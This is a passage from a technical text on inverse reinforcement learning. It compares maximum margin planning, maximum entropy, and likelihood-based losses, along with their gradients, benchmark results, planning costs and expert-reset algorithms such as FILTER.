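Policy matching measures a reward's fit by the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. That loss is nearly flat wherever the learner is confidently wrong, and its gradient requires the derivative of $Q^*$ with respect to every parameter. Other methods keep the outer loop and change the loss. Some compare the expert's total reward with what a planner could earn, and some compute how probable the expert's actions were. The loss also determines whether the inner solve must return a single path, a set of visit frequencies, or a Q-function with its derivatives.

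### Comparing the expert with the best plan

Under a linear reward $r=w\cdot\phi$, the expert earns $w\cdot\mu_E$ in total, and an optimal policy earns the largest value of $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$ that any policy can reach. The simplest loss is the difference,

$$J(w)=\max_\pi\, w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E ,$$

which is zero when the expert's behaviour is optimal for $w$ and positive otherwise. Away from ties, a small change in $w$ doesn't change the best policy, so the gradient is $\mu(\pi_w)-\mu_E$, the planner's feature expectations minus the expert's. A descent step raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the planner does. In their paper on parsers, Neu and Szepesvári call this the perceptron algorithm, after the classical method for training linear classifiers.

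The loss has a trivial solution. With all weights at zero, every policy is optimal and the loss is zero whatever the expert did. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, ruled this out by requiring the expert to beat every other plan by a margin that grows with how far the plan departs from the demonstration. A penalty $l(s,a)\ge 0$ measures the departure. In route planning it can be 1 for every location the expert did not visit. For a single demonstration, the loss and its subgradient are

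$$J(w)=\max_\pi\bigl[w\cdot\mu(\pi)+l(\pi)\bigr]-w\cdot\mu_E+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad g=\mu(\pi_l)-\mu_E+\lambda w .$$

Here $l(\pi)$ is the total penalty of policy $\pi$, $\pi_l$ is the policy that attains the maximum, and the last term keeps the weights small.

Although it is called a penalty, this term gives the planner extra reward for departing from the demonstration. The inner solve therefore returns a plan that is attractive under the current weights but unlike the expert's, and the update makes that plan less attractive. With all weights at zero, the planner returns the plan that differs most from the demonstration, and the loss is positive.

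For the driver who avoids the toll, the only unknown is $\theta$, the number of minutes a euro is worth. With a penalty of 1 on taking the motorway, the planner values the motorway at $-5-2\theta$ and the side street at −8.05. Below $\theta\approx1.52$ it picks the motorway, and the gradient is $-2+\lambda\theta$, so descent raises $\theta$ as long as $\lambda$ is small. Above 1.52 only the $\lambda$ term remains, and it pulls $\theta$ back down. The method therefore settles at 1.52, whereas the demonstrations alone show only that $\theta$ exceeds 1.02. The margin selects one of the many values that fit the demonstrations, but which one depends on the penalty the designer chooses. A penalty of 2 would give 2.02, which happens to be close to the driver's true value, and a penalty of 3 would give 2.52.

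The loss is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions plus a quadratic, so descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum. It has kinks where the best plan changes. Ratliff and colleagues proved that with a constant step size, the weights approach the minimum quickly but may stop a short distance away. With steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, the weights reach the minimum, but more slowly. They also considered a learner that sees planning problems one at a time. If some set of weights satisfies every margin, the learner's total planning loss over $n$ problems grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{n\ln n}$, so the average loss per problem goes to zero.

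The inner solve only has to return one best plan. Ratliff and colleagues could have written the whole problem as a quadratic program, but solving it is at least as hard as solving a decision process by linear programming. The subgradient let them use A*, a fast shortest-path algorithm. A* needs positive costs, so the outer loop resets any weight that would make a cost negative. On overhead terrain maps, a demonstration that kept to the road and another that kept out of sight led to clearly different routes in a region not used for training.

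Several other algorithms use nearly the same update. Neu and Szepesvári showed that removing the penalty and the $\lambda$ term leaves the perceptron. Multiplying each weight by a factor, instead of adding to it, turns the perceptron into Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights algorithm. That algorithm keeps the weights non-negative, so the user must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. Setting the penalty to zero and $\lambda$ to 1, with a special rule for step sizes, gives the projection algorithm, a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

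### Giving every path a probability

People rarely behave optimally, and a margin makes little sense when no reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raised this objection and replaced the single best plan with a probability for every path. If $f_\zeta$ is the feature total along path $\zeta$ and the transitions are deterministic, then

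$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{w\cdot f_{\zeta'}} .$$

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. It gives the most spread-out distribution over paths that has the same average feature totals as the expert, so it adds no preference beyond what is needed to match those totals.

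The loss is minus the average log-probability of the expert's paths:

$$J(w)=\log Z(w)-w\cdot\mu_E,\qquad \nabla J(w)=\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta-\mu_E .$$

The gradient is again the learner's features minus the expert's, but the learner's features are now an average over all paths. (The basic method doesn't discount, so $\mu_E$ is a simple sum here.) At the minimum, the learner's features equal the expert's, which is the condition Abbeel and Ng needed for the learner to earn as much reward as the expert.

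Listing every path is impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the average with two sweeps over the states. The backward sweep starts at the end and finds, for each state, the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all paths that start there. The probability of taking an action in a state is the share of that sum from paths that begin with the action. The forward sweep starts from the initial state, applies these probabilities step by step, and adds up the expected visits to each state. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and summing over the states gives the average.

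When transitions are random, the exact distribution is intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The backward sweep then averages exponentials over the possible outcomes, which greatly overvalues risky actions. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability. Its expected reward is −5, but the sweep gives it a value of $\log(0.5+0.5e^{-10})\approx-0.69$, so the model gives it a higher probability than an action with a guaranteed reward of −1.

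Ziebart and colleagues criticised the Boltzmann policy on $Q^*$, which policy matching uses. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, and the other two share a road at first and split later. The two roads out of A have equal Q-values, so the Boltzmann policy takes each half the time and gives the three paths probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The maximum entropy model gives each path a third. The Boltzmann policy's probabilities are uneven because a path competes only with the alternatives at each junction, not with all other paths, a problem known in sequence modelling as label bias.

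Whether it is better to give each path a probability of one third depends on the expert. If the two paths that share a road differ only in which side of a park they pass, a driver may well see two options rather than three. Neu and Szepesvári add that good behaviour often doesn't require reproducing the expert's distribution over paths. They also question whether the 2008 method counts as inverse reinforcement learning, since its loss never uses an optimal policy.

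### Making the expert's actions probable

Maximum likelihood can also work one action at a time. Ratia and colleagues keep the Boltzmann policy on the ordinary $Q^*$ and choose the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. For one recorded action,

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_k}=\beta\Bigl(\psi_k(s,a)-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b\mid s)\,\psi_k(s,b)\Bigr),$$

where $\psi_k$ is the derivative of $Q^*$ with respect to $\theta_k$, as in policy matching. The gradient sums this over the demonstrations. The inner solve therefore has to return $Q^*$ and also $\psi_k$ for every action in every demonstrated state, including actions the expert never took.

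The log-likelihood gradient lacks the factor $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ found in the squared-loss gradient, because differentiating the logarithm divides by it. This removes the plateau. In the two-state example, a plain gradient step on the squared loss barely moved the learner from the guess $a=5$, $b=0$, where it goes Right with probability 0.0067. The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to the gap $0.9b-a$ is $0.8-p$, the expert's probability of going Right minus the learner's. A step of size 1 on the log-likelihood raises the learner's probability to 0.028, and four steps raise it above one half.

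The logarithm also penalizes confident mistakes much more than the squared loss does. If the learner gives the expert's action a probability of one in a thousand, the squared loss in that state is about 2 and the log loss is 6.9. At one in a million, the squared loss is still about 2, but the log loss has doubled. This makes the likelihood sensitive to errors in the recordings, since a single mistaken action by the expert can greatly change the learned reward.

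This likelihood is not concave in general, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. Suppose the second state in the example offers two actions with rewards $b$ and $c$, so that going Right is worth $0.9\max(b,c)$, and the demonstrations show only that the expert goes Right. Setting $(b,c)$ to either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ makes Right worth 0.9. Their midpoint, $(0.5,0.5)$, makes Right worth only 0.45 and so has a lower likelihood than either, which is impossible for a concave function.

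Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, smooths the kinks in $Q^*$ by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average over actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. Value iteration then updates the Q-values and their derivatives together, using

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),\qquad \frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial w_k}=\sum_a\Bigl(\pi(a\mid s)\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial w_k}+Q(s,a)\frac{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial w_k}\Bigr).$$

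The last term accounts for changes in the policy and is unnecessary in the greedy version. The likelihood is smooth after any finite number of passes. Vroman left open whether the passes converge over an infinite horizon.

### A likelihood that telescopes

With the soft Q-function, the derivative of Q disappears from the answer. The soft agent earns the entropy of its policy at each step on top of the reward. The entropy bonus makes a policy $\pi$ worth $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ in state $s$. By Jensen's inequality this is at most $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$ reaches that limit. The optimal soft agent therefore satisfies

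$$Q(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\quad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\quad \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)} .$$

Value iteration converges here too, to exactly one solution, with no ties to break.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, maximise the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions under this policy,

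$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the expert's trajectories. The logarithm of the policy is $Q-V$. Substituting the equation for $Q$ gives

$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\bigr]-V(s_t).$$

Now multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps. Step 0 contributes $+\gamma V(s_1)$ on average, and step 1 contributes $-\gamma V(s_1)$. Step 1 also contributes $+\gamma^2V(s_2)$, which step 2 cancels, and so on. Only the value of the starting state survives:

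$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_0)\bigr].$$

The log-likelihood is the expert's return minus the soft value of the start.

The first term is easy to differentiate, because the expert's trajectories do not depend on $\theta$. For the second, the derivative of a log-sum-exp is a weighted average whose weights are the policy's own probabilities:

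$$\nabla V(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q(s,a),\qquad \nabla Q(s,a)=\nabla r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla V(s').$$

Substituting each equation into the other, again and again, follows the policy forward in time and collects one reward derivative per step. The result is the expected discounted total of $\nabla r_\theta$ under the learner's policy, so

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_E\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

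*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same recursion for problems with a fixed number of steps.

To estimate this gradient, a program can run the learner's policy, add up the reward derivatives along the way, and compare the total with the same total along the demonstrations, without computing the derivative of a Q-value. One set of runs gives the gradient for all the parameters, which matters when the reward is a neural network with thousands of them. Zeng and colleagues build a single-loop method on this formula.

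The same cancellation fails for the ordinary Q-function. There the Bellman equation passes back the value $V^*(s)=\max_bQ^*(s,b)$, but the Boltzmann policy divides by a sum of exponentials. Repeating the calculation leaves a remainder at every state the expert visits,

$$\log\sum_b e^{\beta\,(Q^*(s_t,b)-V^*(s_t))},$$

which depends on how much worse each alternative action is. Differentiating it requires $\psi_k$ for all those actions.

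The soft agent also handles the two earlier puzzles differently. It averages values over random outcomes, so it values the gamble between 0 and −10 at −5. Without discounting, the road that splits later gains a bonus of $\log 2$ for the extra choice, so the agent is twice as likely to take it as the other road, and each of the three paths from A to B has a probability of one third. When transitions are deterministic, the soft agent's likelihood equals that of maximum entropy IRL.

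The telescoping works only on whole trajectories, since the value at one step cancels against the value at the next, whereas the ordinary likelihood can use scattered state-action pairs. It also weights the action at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so with a discount of 0.9 the eleventh action counts about a third as much as the first. If transitions are random, the cancellation holds on average but not for each recorded trajectory, because the next recorded state may have a higher or lower value than expected.

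### Maximum likelihood and maximum entropy

The soft likelihood and the maximum entropy principle are two descriptions of one problem when the reward is linear. Suppose the aim is to find the policy with the greatest discounted entropy $H(\pi)$ among those that match the expert's feature expectations. Attaching a multiplier to each matching condition gives the Lagrangian

$$H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\bigl(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\bigr).$$

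For fixed $\theta$, the terms that involve $\pi$ are $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)+H(\pi)$, which is the objective of a soft agent with reward $\theta\cdot\phi$, so the multipliers are reward weights. The Lagrangian's maximum over $\pi$ is $\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]-\theta\cdot\mu_E$, which equals $-L(\theta)$. The dual problem minimises this over $\theta$, which is the same as maximising the likelihood.

Zeng and colleagues proved strong duality, which means that the two problems have the same optimal value, $-L(\theta^*)=H(\pi^*)$. Their theorem omits the minus sign, but it is needed because, with a finite set of actions, a log-likelihood cannot be positive and an entropy cannot be negative. They present the result as new for the discounted problem, although *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) had already relied on strong duality there.

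Duality also shows why the likelihood is concave for linear rewards. The soft value is the maximum over policies of $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)+H(\pi)$, which is affine in $\theta$ for each policy, so the soft value is convex. Subtracting it from the linear term $\theta\cdot\mu_E$ leaves a concave function. Any point where the gradient vanishes is therefore a global maximum, where the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's. Whatever the starting guess, bad results cannot come from getting stuck in a poor local maximum.

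Concavity doesn't guarantee a unique or even a finite answer. In the two-state example, the redundant direction remains, so the answer isn't unique, and if the expert always goes Right, ascent increases the gap between the rewards without limit. When the reward is a neural network, concavity is lost too. The gradient formula still holds, but ascent may end at a point that is only locally best.

Written this way, the soft likelihood resembles maximum margin planning. Both losses take the highest value any policy achieves for return plus a bonus, then subtract the expert's return. The bonus is the margin penalty in maximum margin planning and the entropy in the soft likelihood. In both cases, the gradient is the feature expectations of the policy that achieves the highest value minus those of the expert. All losses in the table are to be minimised.

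| Method | Loss | Gradient | What the inner solve returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matching | $\sum_{s,a} d_E(s)\,(\pi_\theta-\pi_E)^2$ | $2\sum_{s,a} d_E(s)\,(\pi_\theta-\pi_E)\,\partial\pi_\theta$ | $Q^*$ and its derivatives |
| Maximum margin planning | $\max_\pi[w\cdot\mu(\pi)+l(\pi)]-w\cdot\mu_E+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $\mu(\pi_l)-\mu_E+\lambda w$ | One best plan, with the penalty included |
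| Maximum entropy IRL | $\log Z(w)-w\cdot\mu_E$ | Expected minus expert features | Visit frequencies over all paths |
| Likelihood, ordinary Q | $-\sum_{s,a} d_E(s)\,\pi_E\log\pi_\theta$ | $-\sum_{s,a} d_E(s)\,\pi_E\,\partial\log\pi_\theta$ | $Q^*$ and its derivatives |
| Likelihood, soft Q | $\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}_E[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta]$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_E[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta]$ | The soft policy, or runs of it |

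### How much does the choice matter in practice?

Ziebart and colleagues compared three of these approaches on taxi routes in Pittsburgh. Their road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 25 drivers supplied GPS records of over 100,000 miles. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and used them to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their starting points and destinations. To save time, they restricted the maximum entropy model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

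The most likely route under the maximum entropy model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model with the Boltzmann policy on $Q^*$, 75.3 for maximum margin planning, and 72.4 for predicting the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues report that their model's advantages are statistically significant, but some are small. The lowest-cost route under the Boltzmann model's weights matched 77.7 per cent, about one point less than the maximum entropy model's route. The two models differed more in the probabilities they assigned. On average, the maximum entropy model made the driver's actual route nearly three times as probable as the Boltzmann model did. So the choice of loss mattered more for forecasting how often drivers take each route than for finding a good route.

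Neu and Szepesvári ran the broadest comparison, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. They wrote five algorithms in one framework (projection, multiplicative weights, maximum margin planning, policy matching and maximum entropy), added the perceptron, and trained the parser from the previous section with all six. Because the number of possible parses is enormous, the maximum entropy method averaged over only the 50 best. A hundred passes through the training data took about 8 hours with maximum margin planning, 10% longer with policy matching, and 13 hours with maximum entropy.

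On the standard test set, policy matching did best, removing 26.46 per cent of the baseline parser's error, measured by F1, compared with about 23.4 per cent for maximum margin planning and 20.73 per cent for maximum entropy. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which trains and tests on ten different splits of the data, none of the three had a significant lead over the others. The best versions of policy matching and maximum margin planning each removed about 17 per cent of the error, and maximum entropy removed about 16 per cent. All three did significantly better than the perceptron and multiplicative weights. Neu and Szepesvári concluded that the field's habit of reporting results on one test set can be misleading.

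The choice of step sizes also changed which method did best. Without regularisation, maximum entropy led when the step sizes shrank like $1/k$, maximum margin planning led narrowly with constant steps, and policy matching led when they shrank like $1/\sqrt{k}$. Maximum entropy was the least sensitive to this choice. The projection algorithm did worse than the baseline, but this was not a fair test of Abbeel and Ng's method. Neu and Szepesvári left out its final mixing of policies because they wanted a parser that always gives the same answer for a given sentence.

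Vroman compared seven algorithms on a 16-by-16 grid with 16 features. Given enough demonstrations, the likelihood method and policy matching earned the most reward. A maximum entropy method did worse and gave its highest weight to the wrong feature, but it ran for 100 iterations while the others ran for 1,000. That difference and the small number of repetitions (five) make the experiment weak evidence about maximum entropy.

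### Sailing with three losses and three derivatives

Ratia and colleagues argue that grids with random rewards are poor tests because a learner can do well on them just by finding the goal. On their narrow-passage grid, the likelihood method came closest to the expert, earning 0.987, and its results varied less between runs than those of policy matching and multiplicative weights. All three methods came close to the expert on a second grid, where the agent had to follow marked paths.

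Their sailing problem showed clearer differences between the methods. They combined each loss with three ways of computing the derivative of $Q^*$: iterating the fixed-point equation until it converged, inverting a matrix, or stopping the iteration after one step. They used the same calculation to get the feature expectations for multiplicative weights. The table gives the average total reward of the learned policy over ten runs, with the time for 100 iterations in brackets. The expert's reward was −11.76.

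| Loss | Full fixed point | Matrix inverse | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, ordinary Q | −11.76 (332 s) | −11.76 (53 s) | −11.76 (35 s) |
| Policy matching | −1,630 (376 s) | −2,035 (48 s) | −416 (37 s) |
| Multiplicative weights | −15,440 (523 s) | −395 (48 s) | −16,814 (35 s) |

The likelihood method matched the expert's reward in every column, but not by copying more of the expert's actions. With the one-step derivative, policy matching chose the expert's action in 93.91 per cent of states, the same share as the likelihood method with the matrix inverse, yet its reward was −416. The likelihood method did better because it avoided the few turns into the wind that sharply reduce reward. Its heavier penalty on confident mistakes probably helped, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

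Differences within a row are harder to interpret. Because those turns carry such large penalties, a single bad run could explain the spread in policy matching. The gap between −15,440 and −395 for multiplicative weights is especially puzzling, because the full fixed point and the matrix inverse should give the same numbers.

This follows from substituting one formula into the other. For a linear reward, the matrix method first solves for the feature totals that the optimal policy collects from each state. Write $\phi_{\pi^*}(s)$ for the average of feature $k$ over the policy's actions in state $s$, $P_{\pi^*}$ for the transition matrix under the policy, and $P_a$ for the transition matrix of action $a$. The method computes

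$$u=(I-\gamma P_{\pi^*})^{-1}\phi_{\pi^*},\qquad \psi_a=\phi_a+\gamma P_a u .$$

Averaging the second equation over the optimal policy's actions gives $\phi_{\pi^*}+\gamma P_{\pi^*}u$. Multiplying the first by $I-\gamma P_{\pi^*}$ shows that this is just $u$. So $u$ is the policy's average of $\psi$, and putting that average back into the second equation gives

$$\psi_k(s,a)=\phi_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_b\pi^*(b\mid s')\,\psi_k(s',b),$$

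which is the fixed-point equation for a greedy policy. It has only one solution, so both methods must find it, and what Ratia and colleagues call the "independence assumption" of the matrix version adds no error of its own. The discrepancy in the table must come from something else, such as random demonstrations, tie-breaking or iterations that stopped too early. Ratia and colleagues write that it needs further investigation.

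They also write that the fixed-point method takes exponential time and the matrix inverse polynomial time. The claim about the fixed-point method is wrong for the usual way of iterating, which stores a value for every state and action. One pass takes at most about $|S|^2|A|$ multiplications per parameter, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 44 passes with a discount of 0.9 and about 460 with 0.99, however many states there are. A program that followed every possible future without storing results would take exponential time in the number of steps it looked ahead, and perhaps theirs worked this way. Their timings don't show how computation time grows, because they were all measured at a single problem size. On the path-following grid, an iteration of the likelihood method took 2.98 seconds with the full fixed point, 1.14 with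 the inverse and 0.48 with one step.

On the sailing task, 100 iterations of the likelihood method took 35 seconds with the one-step derivative, including all the planning. The run with the full fixed-point calculation took 332 seconds. If planning took about as long in that run, roughly 298 of those seconds went to the derivative. The soft likelihood avoids that calculation, so most of its time goes to planning.

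## What does the inner solve cost as the state space grows?

With the soft likelihood, planning takes up most of the time in each outer step. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, planning requires only computation, which grows with the number of states. Otherwise, the learner must also try actions to find out where they lead, which can take far longer than the computation.

### Counting the operations

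A sweep of value iteration costs the same as a pass of the fixed-point equation, about $|S|^2|A|$ multiplications, because each of the $|S||A|$ updates averages over all possible next states. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. To shrink the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting size, the planner needs $n$ sweeps, where

$$\gamma^n\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

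Neu and Szepesvári tested policy matching on a grid with 100 states, four actions and five features. With an assumed discount of 0.9 and tolerance of 0.001, each solve on this grid takes 66 sweeps of 40,000 multiplications, or about 2.6 million multiplications in total. 100 outer steps take 264 million. With a discount of 0.99, each solve would take 688 sweeps.

Policy matching also runs one policy evaluation per reward parameter to compute derivatives. Each evaluation takes about as many sweeps as planning, so five features add 13.2 million multiplications per outer step. The total for 100 steps is about 1.6 billion multiplications, five sixths of them for derivatives. At a billion multiplications per second, this takes a second or two.

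The evaluations for all the parameters involve the same matrix, so a program can factorise it once and reuse the result. Factorising takes about $|S|^3/3$ multiplications, or 333,000 on the grid, compared with 13.2 million for the sweeps. The count grows with the cube of the number of states, however, so factorising is a poor choice for large problems.

The other way to save computation is to start each solve from the previous solution. If an outer step changes the reward by at most 1 per cent of its maximum size, the optimal Q-function changes by at most 1 per cent of its maximum possible size. The planner then only has to reduce the error tenfold to reach the same tolerance, which takes 22 sweeps instead of 66.

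### Ten coordinates with ten values each

A grid position has two coordinates, while the state of a robot arm with five joints has ten, the angle and speed of each joint. If each coordinate can take ten values, which is coarse for an arm, there are $10^{10}$ states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, a problem called the curse of dimensionality.

The table gives the time for one solve with four actions and 66 sweeps, at a billion multiplications per second. The last column assumes that each action has at most five possible outcomes.

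| Coordinates | States | Any next state possible | At most five next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 26 seconds | 13 milliseconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 3 days | 1.3 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 840,000 years | 3.7 hours |

Sparse transitions make planning much faster because the planner can skip next states with zero probability. If an action has at most $k$ outcomes, a sweep takes $|S||A|k$ operations instead of $|S|^2|A|$. But the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A hundred solves of the largest problem would take about 15 days, and the table of Q-values would fill 320 gigabytes. Using twenty values per coordinate instead of ten would multiply both the time and the memory by about a thousand.

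Function approximation replaces the table with a model such as a neural network. The computation per update then depends on the size of the model and the number of sampled transitions. However, the model can generally only approximate $Q^*$, so the inner solve is no longer guaranteed to be accurate.

One exception is the linear Markov decision process, which Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, use to study IRL in large problems. In this model, both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, $r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s')$. Lazzati and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps, but the same calculation applies with discounting. Substituting both into the Bellman equation gives

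$$Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\Bigl(\theta+\gamma\sum_{s'}\mu(s')V(s')\Bigr).$$

Every Q-function is therefore linear in the same features, and the planner has to find only $d$ numbers, however many states there are.

### When the learner has to explore

All these counts assume known transition probabilities. Without them, a learner has to find good behaviour by trial and error, and each trial takes time on a robot or in a simulator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) showed that the number of trials can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

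They describe IRL as a game. One player picks a reward under which the expert beats the learner by as much as possible, and the other picks a policy to close the gap:

$$\min_\pi\max_f\; J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ earns under reward $f$ over an episode of $T$ steps. Most methods make the policy player's move by solving a reinforcement learning problem from scratch.

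Swamy and colleagues' worst case is a tree. The learner starts at the root, picks one of $|A|$ branches at each step, and ends at a leaf after $T$ steps. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so the learner can't tell whether it is on the right path until it reaches the end, and it may have to try every leaf to find the rewarded one. With four actions, there are about a million leaves after 10 steps and about a trillion after 20. They proved that the standard algorithms need a number of interactions at least proportional to $|A|^T$ to get within half of the best possible reward.

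This result applies to one way of doing IRL. Behavioural cloning could copy this expert from a single demonstration, which shows the whole path. The IRL learner does badly because it uses the demonstrations only to choose the reward, and the inner solve ignores them. The number of leaves in the tree is also $|A|^T$, so the cost is exponential in the horizon but not in the number of states.

### Starting from the expert's states

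Swamy and colleagues address this by resetting the learner to states from the demonstrations. Suppose the reward in the tree is at the expert's leaf. The learner starts one step before the end of the expert's path, tries the four actions and keeps the one that earns the reward. Then it starts two steps before the end, tries the four actions there, and follows what it has already learned. Repeating this back to the start of a 10-step path takes 40 trials instead of about a million.

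If the current reward is at some other leaf, this search will probably miss it. That doesn't matter, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert under every reward the other player picks, not find the best policy for any of them.

They turned this into two algorithms. Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) learns a separate policy for each time step, working backwards. For step $t$ it repeatedly

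1. starts the learner in a state that the expert visited at step $t$,
2. takes a random action,
3. follows the policies already learned for later steps until the episode ends.

It then picks the policy for step $t$ that best matches the expert under the least favourable reward. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) learns a single policy for all time steps by starting from the expert's states at random times.

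Each round of either algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

interactions to keep the error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. The formula comes from a standard bound on averages. Totals can be as large as $T$, and correcting for the random action multiplies them by up to $|A|$, so an accurate average takes about $(T|A|/\epsilon)^2$ runs of up to $T$ steps each.

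The bound is polynomial but large. For the tree with four actions, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a hidden constant of 1, all rounds of MMDP together need about 490 million interactions at a horizon of 10, which is more than trying every leaf would take. At a horizon of 20, they need about 15 billion, while the tree has a trillion leaves.

### Errors that compound

Resets, which start training runs at random points on the expert's path, can leave a learner with a small training error but a large loss. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and a wrong first action leaves the learner stuck and losing one point per step. If the learner makes this mistake in 10 per cent of episodes, it loses about 10 points per episode on average. But with resets, it starts only one in 100 training runs at the first step, so its average training error is 0.001. Swamy and colleagues proved that the loss can be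 as large as the training error times $T^2$, which here is $0.001\times100^2=10$. If the learner always trains from the real starting state, its loss is at most the training error times $T$, because the training error already includes the consequences of early mistakes.

Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic worst case and needs no interaction. The advantage of resets is that the learner can run its later policies while training earlier ones. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, where the expert stays in the middle and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, and all later policies go straight. A clone stays in the middle on the first step, so a slip puts it in the bottom row for the rest of the episode. MMDP runs the later policies before choosing the first action, so it learns to move up first, and a slip then only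 returns it to the middle row.

FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) starts each training run from an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and normally otherwise. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives NRMM, and $\alpha=0$ gives standard IRL. The probability can stay fixed or fall during training. Lowering it lets the learner first find a decent policy quickly and then correct its early mistakes. The loss is at most the smaller of $\bar\epsilon\,T^2$ and $\bar\epsilon_{RL}\,T$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the training error from expert states and $\bar\epsilon_{RL}$ is the error from normal starts. However, training on a mixture doesn't guarantee that either error is small, and Swamy and colleagues say it is difficult to prove a stronger guarantee.

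The FILTER experiments used simulated walking robots and two large mazes crossed by a four-legged "ant". Each learner received 25 demonstrations. In the walking tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because plain behavioral cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. In four of the five environments, FILTER found strong policies with fewer interactions than a tuned version of standard adversarial IRL. These counts exclude the extra runs that both methods needed to train the reward. Resetting the learner to expert states half the time worked best for walking, while resetting it every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

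The maze results are less clear evidence for resets than they appear. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the FILTER paper, reports that FILTER's best maze results also used expert transitions as training data. The original paper did not mention this. In the 2024 paper's own maze experiments, FILTER earned no reward.

### What if the robot can't be reset?

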